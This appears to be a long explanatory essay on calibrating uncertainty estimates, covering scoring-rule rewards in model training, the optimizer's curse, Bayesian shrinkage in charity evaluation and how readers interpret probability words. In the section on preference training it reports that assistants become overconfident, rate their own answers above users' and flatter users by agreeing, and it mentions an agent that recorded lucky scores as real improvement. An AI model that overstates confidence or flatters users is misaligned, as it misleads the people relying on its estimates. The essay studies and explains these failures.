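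This reward has a weakness on very hard questions, where even the best answer will probably be wrong. An answer with a 5% chance of being correct earns 0.05² = 0.0025 on average, hardly more than no answer. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used the same reward to train an 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 questions generated from news articles, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. The model answered "Unknown" at near-zero confidence about 40% of the time. They then added another point for a correct answer, which raises the expected reward for the 5% answer to 0.0525. "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers, and accuracy rose without worsening the Brier score.

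### Extending the reward to quantities

These rewards only work when an answer is either right or wrong, and an estimate of 3,000 deaths will almost never be exactly right. A developer could instead reward the model for being close, for example by penalising the squared distance from the true value. But the model would then score best by giving the same central number every time, which would remove the scatter between answers that might have shown how uncertain it was.

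Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, scored a whole set of guesses at once. They used the continuous ranked probability score, a proper scoring rule for distributions. In the form they used, it is

score = −(average distance from the guesses to the true value) + ½ × (average distance between two guesses drawn at random)

The first term in the score favors guesses close to the truth, and the second keeps them from all settling on the same number. The reward for each guess is the difference between the score of the whole set and the score of the set without that guess.

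One of their examples can be restated in deaths. Suppose a past disaster killed 5,000 people and the model's three guesses are 3,000, 4,000 and 8,000. Under squared error, 8,000 is the worst guess. The full set scores −889, but without the 8,000 it would score −1,250, because both remaining guesses would be too low. The 8,000 is therefore credited with 361. Without the 3,000 the set would score −1,000, so the 3,000 is credited with only 111. Training on this score therefore encourages the model to keep making the high guess. For a quantity that could span a factor of 100, a developer would want to measure the distances on a log scale, as with the interval score.

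Park and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict how fast computer code would run, how much memory it would use, and three properties of molecules. With the new reward, the coverage of the model's 90% ranges differed from 90% by an average of 3 percentage points, compared with 15 for ordinary training on example answers and 42 for the squared-error reward. Coverage can't exceed 100%, so a 42-point discrepancy means the ranges were far too narrow. The new reward also made the estimates themselves more accurate. Simply rewarding variety among the guesses did not have the same effect.

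This is the most encouraging result for numerical ranges, because the scatter between a model's repeated answers is normally a poor guide to its error. But Park and colleagues also rescaled the spread of every method's guesses after training, so the reward alone did not produce the 3 points. The model also had thousands of examples of the same kind of quantity it was tested on, and nobody can supply that many for dam failures.

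*From Critic to Confidence*, a July 2026 paper on estimates in healthcare and finance, gauges a model's confidence using a critic, a second network that reinforcement learning often uses to predict how much reward an attempt will earn. If the reward depends on the size of the error, the critic learns to predict the error, and developers can keep using it after training. The critic's predictions matched the real errors significantly better than the confidence the model stated in words. Decision-makers would benefit only if the developer chose to display the critic's figure.

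#### Several answers, each with a probability

An adviser could also describe three ways the dam might fail and give a probability for each. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer each question this way, with three different answers and a confidence for each. The model's reward was the number of correct answers minus the average squared error of the confidences.

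On a medical dataset where several diagnoses could fit a patient's symptoms, a model that gave sets of answers had a calibration error of 0.02 for those sets, compared with 0.13 for a model rewarded only for correct answers. The multi-answer model found more of the plausible diagnoses than one trained to give a single answer, but its first choice was right less often, 43% of the time against 55%.

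The model that gave three answers did worse on hard questions that had one correct answer but left out some information. All three answers were wrong for most of these questions, so the three confidences should usually have added up to much less than 100%. Even after training, the model strongly tended to make them add up to 100%. Its first answer had a calibration error of 0.31, compared with 0.13 for a model trained with the calibration reward to give one answer.

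An official can avoid this trap by asking for probabilities for ranges that together cover every possibility. For the invented dam, these would be 22% for fewer than 1,000 deaths, 59% for 1,000 to 10,000, and 19% for more. Those figures should total 100%, but the probabilities of three failure scenarios should do so only if no fourth is possible.

#### Which scoring rule to use

Every proper scoring rule rewards honest estimates, but the rules differ in how heavily they penalise particular mistakes. If a model gives a disaster a 1% chance and it happens, the Brier penalty is 0.98, only about a fifth more than the 0.81 for an estimate of 10%. Under the log rule, the penalty for the 1% estimate is 4.6, twice the 2.3 for 10%.

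Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) compared five scoring rules in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. They trained five versions of the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B on the same 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events, changing only the scoring rule, and tested each on 965 held-out questions. They made the questions with a method from *Future-as-Label* (2026), which gives the model only news from before a cutoff date and takes the answer from later news.

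| Scoring rule used as reward | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2,8), which stresses low probabilities | 0.168 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8,8), which stresses probabilities near 50% | 0.173 | 0.095 |

All five rules helped, and the one that stresses the middle of the scale helped least. The improvement in the Brier score looks more modest beside a simple benchmark. The events happened in 28.5% of the test questions, so a forecaster who always said "28.5%" would score 0.204, with a calibration error of zero. Part of the training's benefit may have come from moving estimates closer to this base rate, since the trained models gave many more low probabilities than the original. An analysis of the errors suggests that the trained models also used the evidence better,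 especially the one trained on the Brier score.

The log-trained version varied least from one answer to the next, which matters to an official who asks only once. But most of the comparison uses a single training run per rule. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier training with three random seeds, the small differences in overall performance varied between seeds, although each version kept its own pattern of error. The results support using a proper rule much more clearly than they support choosing a particular one.

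### How preference training affects confidence

Chat assistants usually also go through preference training. People compare pairs of answers, a "reward model" learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and the assistant learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Several studies have found that preference training makes assistants sound surer than they should. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked small models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10. The ratings were spread out before preference training and bunched near the top afterward. To find the cause, the researchers had reward models score identical answers with either a high or a low confidence rating attached. The reward models consistently gave higher scores to answers with the high rating, whether the answer was good or bad.

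Hedging words have a similar effect. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The people whose choices are used to train such models showed no preference for emphasis, but they were biased against hedging. An assistant trained this way would learn to say "3,000 people would die" rather than "perhaps 3,000". If raters also mark down wide ranges, the assistant would learn to give narrower ones, although neither study measured ranges.

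Leng and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, they retrained the reward model to give higher scores to good answers stated with high confidence and to bad answers stated with low confidence. In the second, they kept the original reward model but adjusted its scores, raising the reward for confidence when an answer was better than the recent average and lowering it when the answer was worse. Both remedies reduced calibration error. On a set of school mathematics problems, the first cut it by 6.4 percentage points for one model and raised accuracy by 2.7 points.

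*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open-weight models before and after the training that turns them into assistants, which includes more than preference training. Calibration error rose by 13.1 percentage points on average after this training, and presenting the question as a chat added another 2.7.

The researchers then showed each model an answer and asked how likely it was to be correct. The answer appeared as the model's own in half the trials and as the user's in the other half. The models were 16 to 27 percentage points more confident in the same answer when it appeared as their own, depending on how the researchers asked. For GPT-5.2 the gap was 8 to 22 points. Models often flatter users by agreeing with them, which would have raised their confidence in the user's answers instead.

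The official can therefore quickly check the model's range of 300 to 30,000 by opening a new conversation, presenting the range as somebody else's, and asking how likely it is to contain the true value. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested this method on questions with right and wrong answers, not on ranges. It reduced overconfidence but didn't eliminate it. When the models judged four competing answers to one question, their confidences should have totalled 100%, but the totals were about 198% to 315% for answers shown as their own and 135% to 243% for answers shown as the user's.

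### Training people

People also tend to give ranges that are too narrow. In *A Progress Report on the Training of Probability Assessors* (1982), Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked students for 98% ranges for quantities they did not know. More than a third of the true values fell outside, about as many as Epstein and colleagues later found for small language models asked for 99% ranges. Showing the students their results helped a good deal, but when they tried again with new quantities, about a fifth of the true values still fell outside, roughly ten times the 2% that should have.

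After the first round of feedback, more practice does little to improve people's calibration. In *Training for Calibration* (1980), Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff had volunteers make 200 probability judgements in each of 11 sessions, with detailed feedback after each session. The volunteers improved considerably, but almost all the improvement came immediately after the first round of feedback. In a second experiment, three sessions worked about as well as 11. The skill carried over modestly to some related tasks and not at all to two others.

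Weather forecasters are the standard example of good calibration. The US National Weather Service has published probabilities of rain since 1965, and Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler reported in 1977 that it rained about as often as the forecasters had said it would. The forecasters' ranges for the next day's temperatures were also close to calibrated. Forecasters have plenty of data and computer guidance, make the same kind of forecast every day, and learn the outcome within a day or so. A dam engineer who estimates how many people a dam failure would kill may never learn whether any of those estimates was accurate.

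The best evidence on short training comes from the forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015. One team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned some of them to a tutorial on probability that taught them, among other things, to start from how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates. Chang, Chen, Mellers and Tetlock reported in *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016) that the tutorial took less than an hour and improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% over the untrained group in each of the four years. Don Moore and colleagues (2017) found that the volunteers were overconfident by only about three percentage points overall, and that training reduced this further.

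The rewards that Turtel and colleagues tested improved their model's Brier score by 7% to 11%. The questions were different, so the match may be a coincidence, but training did not make the forecaster dramatically more accurate in either case.

The benefits of the tournament tutorial carried over between subjects, since the questions ranged from elections to wars and trade. However, nearly all the questions were about the probability of a definite event within about a year. The results are therefore weak evidence of whether an hour's training would help an engineer set the upper bound of a death toll. That task is closer to Alpert and Raiffa's, in which people improved but were still far from well calibrated.

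### When the answer never arrives

A developer can't score a model's estimate when the true value is never observed, so calibration learned on other questions has to carry over. If a dam never fails, for example, nobody will learn how many people a failure would have killed. A charity that pays for vaccinations can count the doses, but it can't observe how many of the children would have died without them, so its cost per life saved remains an estimate.

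Tests on unfamiliar but checkable questions have given mixed results, though more are positive than negative. Damani and colleagues' model remained better calibrated on six new tasks, but its calibration error was seven times as large there as on its training task. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models on mathematics and improved their calibration on science and trivia questions, though noticeable errors remained. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that a method kept its calibration advantage when moved from mathematics to code, and vice versa. Chandak and colleagues found that training on news forecasts improved calibration on tests of factual knowledge and scientific reasoning, which is a larger shift from the training task.

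Other methods have not transferred reliably between different kinds of task. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a way to predict a model's likely success from its internal state. The technique carried over between similar datasets, but the results were "highly inconsistent" between factual recall, logic and mathematics. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026), which studies AI agents that work through tasks in many steps, also found that calibration transfers best between tasks that require similar kinds of thinking. However, a calibrator trained on seven varied datasets gave the best results on an eighth that was not in its training data. Variety in the training questions may therefore matter more than their number.

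None of this work tests whether calibration learned on right-or-wrong questions carries over to ranges for very uncertain quantities. Chandak and colleagues removed every question with a numerical answer from their training data, and Turtel and colleagues used only yes-or-no questions. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that one model similar to Turtel's had not been tried in expert tournaments or with real money at stake. The survey also warns that rewarding a model for single outcomes can teach it to rationalise whatever happened. For example, a model trained on a flood that killed unusually few people might learn reasons why floods are mild.

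Some checks on a model's estimates can be made before the outcome is known. Its probabilities must be consistent, so a model that gives a 20% chance of more than 10,000 deaths must give an 80% chance of 10,000 or fewer. A model that passes every such check can still be wrong by a factor of ten. Chandak and colleagues applied ten tests of this kind to questions about events as late as 2028. Their detailed results show that training reduced inconsistencies by 15% on one measure and 4% on another, although the paper's main text gives 44% and 19%. The model became less consistent on the test that compares an event with its opposite, as in the example above.

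A developer could also let a second model judge the answers. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, calibrated a judge on 1,024 answers that had already been marked, then trained a smaller model using the judge's probability that each answer was correct as the reward. The smaller model's accuracy on a standard mathematics test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, practically the same as when it was trained with the real answer key. But the judge was overconfident on problems that the smaller model mostly failed, where a developer without an answer key would depend on it most. It gave those answers an average 28% chance of being correct, when only 17% were.

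When an estimate can't be checked directly, such as the number of people a dam failure would kill, developers and trainers can use the parts of it that can be checked. Censuses show how many people live in a valley, records of past floods show what share of the people caught in the water died, and trials show how well a vaccine works. A model or an engineer could practise giving 90% ranges for hundreds of such quantities and receive a score for each. This would test calibration on the kinds of quantities that go into real estimates, across several orders of magnitude. It would not test how well they combine the parts, including how well they judge the correlation between the parts' errors.

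## Mean, median and the correction for optimistic estimates

An adviser with a well-calibrated range still has to decide which single number to put first. For the dam, the mean is far above the median of 3,000 deaths, because the mean of a lognormal distribution is its median multiplied by exp(σ²/2):

3,000 × exp(1.40² / 2) ≈ 8,000

The toll would exceed this mean only about 24% of the time, but an official who hears "we expect 8,000 deaths" will probably picture a typical disaster. Leading with the median instead could lead the official to underestimate the total across many disasters. If a hundred such dams failed, the average total would be 800,000 deaths, not the 300,000 you would get by multiplying the median by a hundred.

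### Which number suits which decision

The mean is the right number when losses add up over many cases or years. A ministry that divides a safety budget between dams and roads needs the average number of deaths each would cause per year. If the dam has a 1-in-10,000 chance of failing each year, the mean death toll gives 0.8 deaths a year and the median gives 0.3, so a ministry that used medians would spend too little on dams. The Bureau of Reclamation calculates the same kind of average when it multiplies the probability of failure by the number of deaths, so it should use the mean death toll.

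The median suits a minister or journalist who asks what would probably happen. It is also the best single guess when overestimates and underestimates of the same size are equally bad, since it minimises the average distance from the true value.

Preparing for a disaster usually calls for a number further up the range. Suppose a planner must decide how many places an emergency mortuary should have, and lacking a place is nine times as bad as having an empty one. Adding a place is worthwhile if the chance of needing it is above 1 in 10, the point at which the two expected harms are equal (0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1). The planner should therefore prepare for the 90th percentile, which is about 18,000 deaths. If lacking a place is 19 times as bad, the planner should prepare for 30,000, the top of the 90% range.

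### How the tail moves the mean

The mean depends heavily on the part of the distribution that the adviser knows least about. Tolls above 30,000, which have a 5% probability, account for 40% of the dam's mean. Tolls above 60,000, the valley's whole population, account for 23% of it. Cutting the distribution off at 60,000 lowers the mean to about 6,300 but lowers the median by less than 100.

The width of the range matters even more. With the median fixed at 3,000, a range that extends a factor of five either way gives a mean of 4,800, and a factor of twenty gives 15,800. Overconfidence narrows the range, so it makes the mean too low even when the median is right. If the dam range had a 79% chance of containing the true value, matching the coverage of the best model in QuantSightBench, the real σ would be about 1.8 and the mean about 16,000, twice the figure the official received.

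For a quantity with no natural upper limit near the range, such as deaths in a pandemic, two advisers can agree on the median and the 90% range and still report very different means. Under the dam's lognormal distribution, the worst 5% of cases average about 64,000 deaths. If they averaged 300,000, the overall mean would be about 20,000 instead of 8,000. An adviser who leads with a mean should therefore state its assumptions about the worst cases.

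### Averaging the cost of saving a life

Averaging cost-effectiveness figures can also mislead, because people quote them both as dollars per life saved and as lives saved per dollar. Suppose a vaccination programme costs $1 million and is equally likely to save 1,000 lives or 100. The cost per life is then either $1,000 or $10,000, an average of $5,500. But the programme saves 550 lives on average, and $1 million divided by 550 is about $1,800 per life.

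The difference can reverse a ranking. A rival programme that reliably saves a life for every $3,000 looks better than the vaccination programme if the latter's figure is $5,500, but worse if it is $1,800. A donor with $1 million who wants to save as many lives as possible should choose the vaccination programme, which would save an expected 550 lives against the rival's 333. The average cost per life would be the right figure for someone who had promised to save a fixed number of lives at any price. But if the programme has any chance of saving nobody, that average is infinite and can't be used.

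The gap grows quickly with uncertainty. If the cost per life is lognormal, with a median of $3,000 and a 90% range of $300 to $30,000, the mean is about $8,000, while inverting the mean number of lives per dollar gives about $1,100. For any lognormal quantity, these two figures differ by a factor of exp(σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of its natural logarithm. Here that factor is 7.1. The median is $3,000 per life whether it is calculated from dollars per life or lives per dollar.

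GiveWell, a research organisation that directs donations to charities, acknowledges in a footnote to *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (December 2023) that all of its inputs should in theory be means, because it aims to maximise expected value. Its models multiply the burden of a problem by the effect of a programme and divide by the cost, and dividing by the mean cost gives a slightly different result from averaging what a dollar buys. The difference rarely matters when costs are well known. In GiveWell's example of mosquito nets in Uganda, reaching a child under five costs $22, with 25th and 75th percentiles of $18 and $30. If that cost is lognormal, the difference is only about 15%.

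### The optimizer's curse

Picking the option with the highest estimate introduces a bias even if each estimate is unbiased on its own, because the chosen option is likely to be one with a large, favourable error. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. Suppose three options are equally good and the estimate of each has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be too high by 0.85 on average. With 30 options, it will be too high by about 2.0.

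This error can be very large when the uncertainty spans orders of magnitude. If an official asked an AI model to rate 30 equally good flood-protection schemes, and each rating was uncertain by a factor of ten either way, the top scheme's rating would typically be about 17 times too high. Asking the model again and averaging the ratings would barely help, because the model would mostly repeat the same error.

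The curse weakens when some options are much better than others, but Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in their original simulation and found that it weakens more slowly than they had reported. When the true values of three options are one standard deviation apart, the chooser picks the best one 73% of the time but should still expect to be disappointed by 0.54 standard deviations, up from the original figure of 0.22. When the values are three standard deviations apart, the expected disappointment falls to 0.07.

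Bidders at auctions face the same problem, called the winner's curse. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a review of the evidence, including the 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, where the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the average winning bid was $10.01. Bidders did worse when there was more competition, with groups of six or seven losing money and groups of three or four making a profit.

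AI agents can also be too optimistic about the option that scores best. *SAGE* (2026) describes a system in which an agent searches for better prompts, adopts whichever change scores best in each round, and records that score as the improvement. The noise in the scores was larger than the real variation between the changes, so luck probably accounted for much of the recorded improvement.

### Correcting an estimate on a log scale

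The usual remedy is to combine the estimate with a prior, a distribution for what options of this kind are usually worth. On a log scale, if both are lognormal, the corrected estimate is a weighted average:

ln(corrected) = w × ln(estimate) + (1 − w) × ln(centre of the prior)

w = prior σ² / (prior σ² + estimate σ²)

Suppose an AI model rates a charity at 30 times a benchmark, with σ = 1.4. Comparable charities are mostly close to the benchmark, so the prior is centred on 1 with σ = 0.7, which puts 90% of them between about a third and three times the benchmark. The weight on the model's estimate is then 0.49 / (0.49 + 1.96) = 0.2. The logarithm of 30 is 3.40, and a fifth of that is 0.68. The corrected estimate is therefore exp(0.68), or about 2 times the benchmark, with a 90% range of 0.7 to 5.5.

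| Estimate | σ of estimate | σ of prior | Weight | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 0.35 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 15 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 6.3 |
| 30 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 5.5 |

A well-studied charity estimated at 10 times the benchmark should therefore rank above a poorly studied one estimated at 30 times, even for a donor who doesn't mind risk, because the rough estimate is mostly noise. The result also depends heavily on the prior. In the last row, a donor who thinks charities vary more widely reaches a value nearly three times as high from the same evidence.

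The correction applies only to raw estimates. If the adviser has already allowed for how rare excellent charities are, correcting the figure again counts that rarity twice. Similarly, if the dam estimate of 300 to 30,000 reflects all the information the model has, including how deadly dam failures usually are, the official should not shrink it. People often can't tell which kind of estimate an AI model has given them, but they can ask separately for the estimate that the specific evidence supports and for the usual results of similar options.

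Technology companies apply this kind of correction to experiments on their products. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) describe a version developed at Meta that sets the amount of shrinkage separately for each experiment. It reduced bias and improved coverage compared with existing methods. A company can estimate its prior from many past experiments, but an official with one dam has no comparable record. *Valuing Winners* (2026) adds that the best correction depends on whether the aim is to estimate the chosen option's value accurately or to choose the option that leaves the least regret.

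### Karnofsky's argument and the replies

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, used this reasoning against a common way of choosing charities in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). Some donors multiply several rough guesses together and give because the resulting value per dollar is very high. Karnofsky argued that a high estimate is more likely to be too high than too low, because excellent opportunities are rare and large errors are common. He was answering donors who may admit that their estimate is shaky but argue that it is as likely to be too low as too high.

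In one of his examples, a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars should rank above one with three reviews averaging 5. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate handled such cases by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer, each at the site's average of 3.66. Its formula would give the two restaurants 4.70 and 3.97.

Dario Amodei worked out the mathematics for charities. If the error grows in proportion to the estimate, then beyond a certain point a larger estimate should influence a donor less. With a prior that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, an estimate of X with an error of X shrinks to X/(X² + 1), which is 0.5 when X is 1, about 0.1 when X is 10 and about 0.01 when X is 100. Karnofsky concluded that donors who multiply a wild estimate by 10% "to be conservative" are not nearly conservative enough. But this decline depends on the assumed shape of the distributions.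 On a log scale with a constant σ, a higher estimate always raises the corrected one, though slowly. With the numbers in the table's first row, an estimate of 300 times the benchmark becomes about 3 times.

Karnofsky did not want donors to run this calculation routinely. He thought people could rarely put their priors into numbers without losing most of what they knew, and he preferred charities with strong evidence from several unrelated sources.

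Much of the debate in the comments was about how broadly the objection applied. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate, agreed that estimates need adjusting but said the post conflated whether to maximise expected value with how to calculate it. Amodei replied that the practical problem was just as important, because explicit calculations are often too hard to do reliably. Jonah S. objected that charities may differ by several orders of magnitude and that intuition is often insensitive to such differences. That seems right, and it is the best reason to keep calculating when the uncertainty is large.

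David Barry showed how much the prior matters. Suppose a published estimate of $100 per life saved puts a treatment in the top 5% of charities. If the middle 95% of charities span four orders of magnitude in cost-effectiveness, a typical charity saves a life for about $4,500. If they span only one order of magnitude, a typical charity saves a life for $260.

The essay *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* defends charities that try to prevent human extinction. It warns against counting the prior twice and argues that Karnofsky's examples work only because their priors practically rule out high values. In one example, the estimate is ten standard deviations above the prior's mean, which makes it about 10²² times less likely under that prior than an average value. The example of 30 times the benchmark is much less extreme. Under its assumptions, about 1.5% of charities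 would receive an estimate that high, so a donor who compared a hundred charities should expect to see one or two.

The essay also points out that, on a log scale, the corrected figure is a median, but a donor who wants the most good per dollar needs the mean. For the charity in the example, the median is 2.0 and the mean is about 2.4, which is still far below 30.

A more basic objection is that nobody can specify these distributions. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) argues that Bayesian corrections are often unrealistic when the uncertainty is poorly understood. The table partly supports this, since doubling the prior's σ changes the answer from 2.0 to 5.5. But taking the estimate of 30 at face value amounts to assuming an infinitely wide prior, which is harder to defend than either prior in the table.

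### What GiveWell and Rethink Priorities do now

GiveWell mostly corrects the inputs to its models, not the final figure. One trial found that treating children for intestinal worms raised their income as adults by 10%, but GiveWell counts only 13% of that effect because nobody has replicated the result and it seems implausibly large. It barely adjusts the evidence for seasonal malaria medicine. In trials, vitamin A supplements reduced young children's risk of death by 19% on average, but GiveWell now estimates a reduction of 1% to 11% in the places it models. It still rates its most recent vitamin A grant at 25 times its cost-effectiveness benchmark.

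Noah Haber, a winner of GiveWell's contest for critiques of its work, instead proposed simulating the full distribution for each programme and ranking programmes by the 20th percentile. GiveWell declined, arguing that this would penalise uncertain programmes twice. The example of the charity at 30 times the benchmark supports GiveWell's argument. The 20th percentile of the raw estimate is about 9, which is still too generous compared with the corrected value of 2. The 20th percentile of the corrected distribution is about 1.2, which is too harsh because the correction has already lowered the estimate for uncertainty.

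GiveWell's method depends on staff noticing which inputs are noisy, which they sometimes fail to do. Its models reduce the estimated effect of mosquito nets by 59% in Chad to account for insecticide resistance, but by only 14% in neighbouring Nigeria, a difference GiveWell now thinks is mostly noise. GiveWell also admits it can't tell whether its corrections bring its estimates closer to the truth, because it rarely observes the true values. *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification* argues for putting a distribution on every input and then correcting the result with an explicit prior, which would at least make the corrections consistent.

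GiveWell plans to publish 25th and 75th percentiles more routinely. It estimates that the nets in Uganda are 18 times as cost-effective as giving people cash, with percentiles of 7 and 27. The range from 7 to 27 should contain the true value only half the time, but readers could easily mistake it for a 90% range. If the distribution is roughly lognormal, the 90% range would be about 3 to 70.

Rethink Priorities, a research group, launched a fund for donors in May 2026. According to its *Methodology*, it runs thousands to millions of simulations for each recipient and reduces the resulting distribution to a score. For a risk-neutral donor, the score is the expected value. Other settings give extra weight to the chance of achieving nothing or doing harm, and one gradually discounts results above the 97.5th percentile. For a lognormal quantity, the top 2.5% of outcomes supply about 29% of the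 mean when σ is 1.4 and about 10% when σ is 0.7, so discounting them lowers the scores of the most uncertain options most. Rethink Priorities calls the cutoff a judgement call. Discounting the tail is not a substitute for shrinkage, because a distribution can be centred far too high without having an unusual tail.

### Decision thresholds and the value of finding out more

How much a better estimate is worth also depends on the decision threshold. Suppose cracks appear in the dam, and evacuating the valley for a week would do as much harm, through accidents and interrupted medical care, as two deaths. If the dam has a 1% chance of failing that week, evacuation is worthwhile when a failure would kill more than 200 people, because 1% of 200 is 2. The whole 90% range is above 200, so the official can order the evacuation without asking anyone to narrow the estimate.

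If the chance of failure is only 1 in 2,500, the threshold rises to 5,000 deaths. The median is below that, and the probability of a higher toll is about 36%. An official who relied on either figure would leave people in their homes. But evacuating would save an average of 8,000 / 2,500 = 3.2 lives, while its drawbacks are equivalent to losing two, so it is still the better choice if each expected death counts equally. The mean matters here because the rare enormous tolls outweigh the many cases in which evacuating proves not to have been worthwhile.

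The estimate is now worth improving. If a study could reveal the exact toll, the official would cancel the evacuation whenever that toll was below 5,000. Averaged over the distribution, this would prevent the equivalent of 0.8 deaths. When the threshold is 200, the same study would prevent the equivalent of only about 0.02 deaths, because it would almost never change the decision. These figures are upper limits, because a real study would leave some uncertainty and the dam might fail before the engineers finished the study.

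In 2025 GiveWell made 18 grants, worth about $39 million in total, specifically to gather information of this kind and improve later funding decisions, according to its *Investing in Information for Greater Future Impact*. One grant paid for a survey of how much iron-fortified flour people in six Indian cities actually ate, and GiveWell used the results in deciding to renew its support for the programme.

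Correcting an estimate can also change whether a study is worth funding. In 2025 GiveWell generally considered programmes that it rated at 8 times its benchmark or more. The raw estimate of 30 has a 90% range of 3 to 300, which includes that threshold, so more research seems worthwhile. After correction with the narrower prior, the range is 0.7 to 5.5 and the chance of exceeding 8 is about 1%, so a donor can probably reject the programme without further research. With the wider prior, the range is about 1 to 28. The median of 5.5 is below the threshold and the mean of about 9 is just above it, so a modest study could easily settle the decision.

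## What readers understand from words, ranges and charts

An AI model can express its estimate for the dam in words, as a range or as a chart. All three can be accurate and still leave the official with very different ideas of how many people might die.

### Probability words

In March 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked one of them, Sherman Kent, what odds they had in mind. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he answered 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which surprised the planners, who had assumed much lower odds. He then asked the other members of the board that had agreed the wording what odds they had meant. One had meant 20 to 80, another 80 to 20, and the rest were somewhere in between.

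Kent and a colleague drew up a table that tied five phrases to numbers. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take 6 points, "probable" meant 75%, give or take 12, and "probably not" meant 30%, give or take 10. "Almost certainly not" meant 7%, give or take 5, which left no phrase for a 15% chance. Kent also wanted to keep "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate. Some colleagues found the scheme too rigid for ordinary prose, and Kent gave up hope of an agreed vocabulary. A later survey of intelligence wording, which Wark describes in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on "probable" and much disagreement about other expressions.

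The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) adopted a fixed scale, on which "very likely" means a probability above 90% and "unlikely" means one below 33%. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a test of that scale in 17 languages, with almost 11,000 valid responses. Participants read eight sentences from the panel's reports and estimated the probability each was meant to convey. In all 25 samples, their estimates were closer to 50% than the panel intended, even though they had the panel's table of definitions.

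Other participants saw the numbers beside the words, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". The share who understood the panel's meaning rose from 27% to 40%, Verma, Howgego and Padma reported for the news site SciDev.Net. The numbers also made readings more alike across languages. Even with the numbers, most people misread the sentences. One cause may be that the panel's definitions of "very likely" and "very unlikely" are much more extreme than everyday usage. Budescu's team based new definitions on how Americans said they used the words, and these matched about 40% of Australian and British readings, compared with 26% for the panel's own.

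Readers also adjust a word to its context. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a review of how people and language models express doubt, reports that people use and understand "possible" for probabilities from 17% to 89%. People take it to mean a higher probability for deafness than for insomnia, even if the two conditions are equally common. Politeness may explain this, since doctors sometimes call a tumour "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is, and many patients take this into account. An official who reads that more than 10,000 deaths are "possible" could take the word as a tactful warning or as a remote chance.

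Words can also push a reader towards a decision. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, describes an experiment about a patient considering a new migraine treatment. Nearly all participants recommended the treatment when told there was "some possibility" it would help, but only a third did when told this was "quite uncertain", although people take both phrases to mean a probability of about 30% to 35%. Of those given only a number, 58% recommended it. For the dam, "there is some chance of more than 10,000 deaths" and "it is quite uncertain that deaths would exceed 10,000" could both describe the same 20% probability, but the first wording favours paying for the standing agreement with neighbouring regions and the second favours saving the money.

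*Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) found a similar pattern with investment advice. Words conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than they conveyed the probability, and numbers did the opposite. Collins and Mandel suggest giving forecasts as numbers and stating any recommendation openly, with reasons. This seems especially sensible for an AI model, since the official may not have asked it what to do.

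### What models mean by the same words

Language models give roughly the same answer as people when asked what "unlikely" means. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) compared the numbers that 19 models assigned to 11 expressions with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did. The widest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for models and 37% for people. Models also gave somewhat higher numbers than people for words such as "unlikely", so a reader may take a model's "unlikely" to mean a smaller chance than the model would assign to it.

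Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a number, asked for a matching phrase, and then asked in a separate query what number the phrase stood for. The final number differed from the original by an average of 4.5 percentage points for GPT-5.5, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5, and 27.7 for Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model. Answering "50" every time would have given a lower average error than Llama's, at 25 points.

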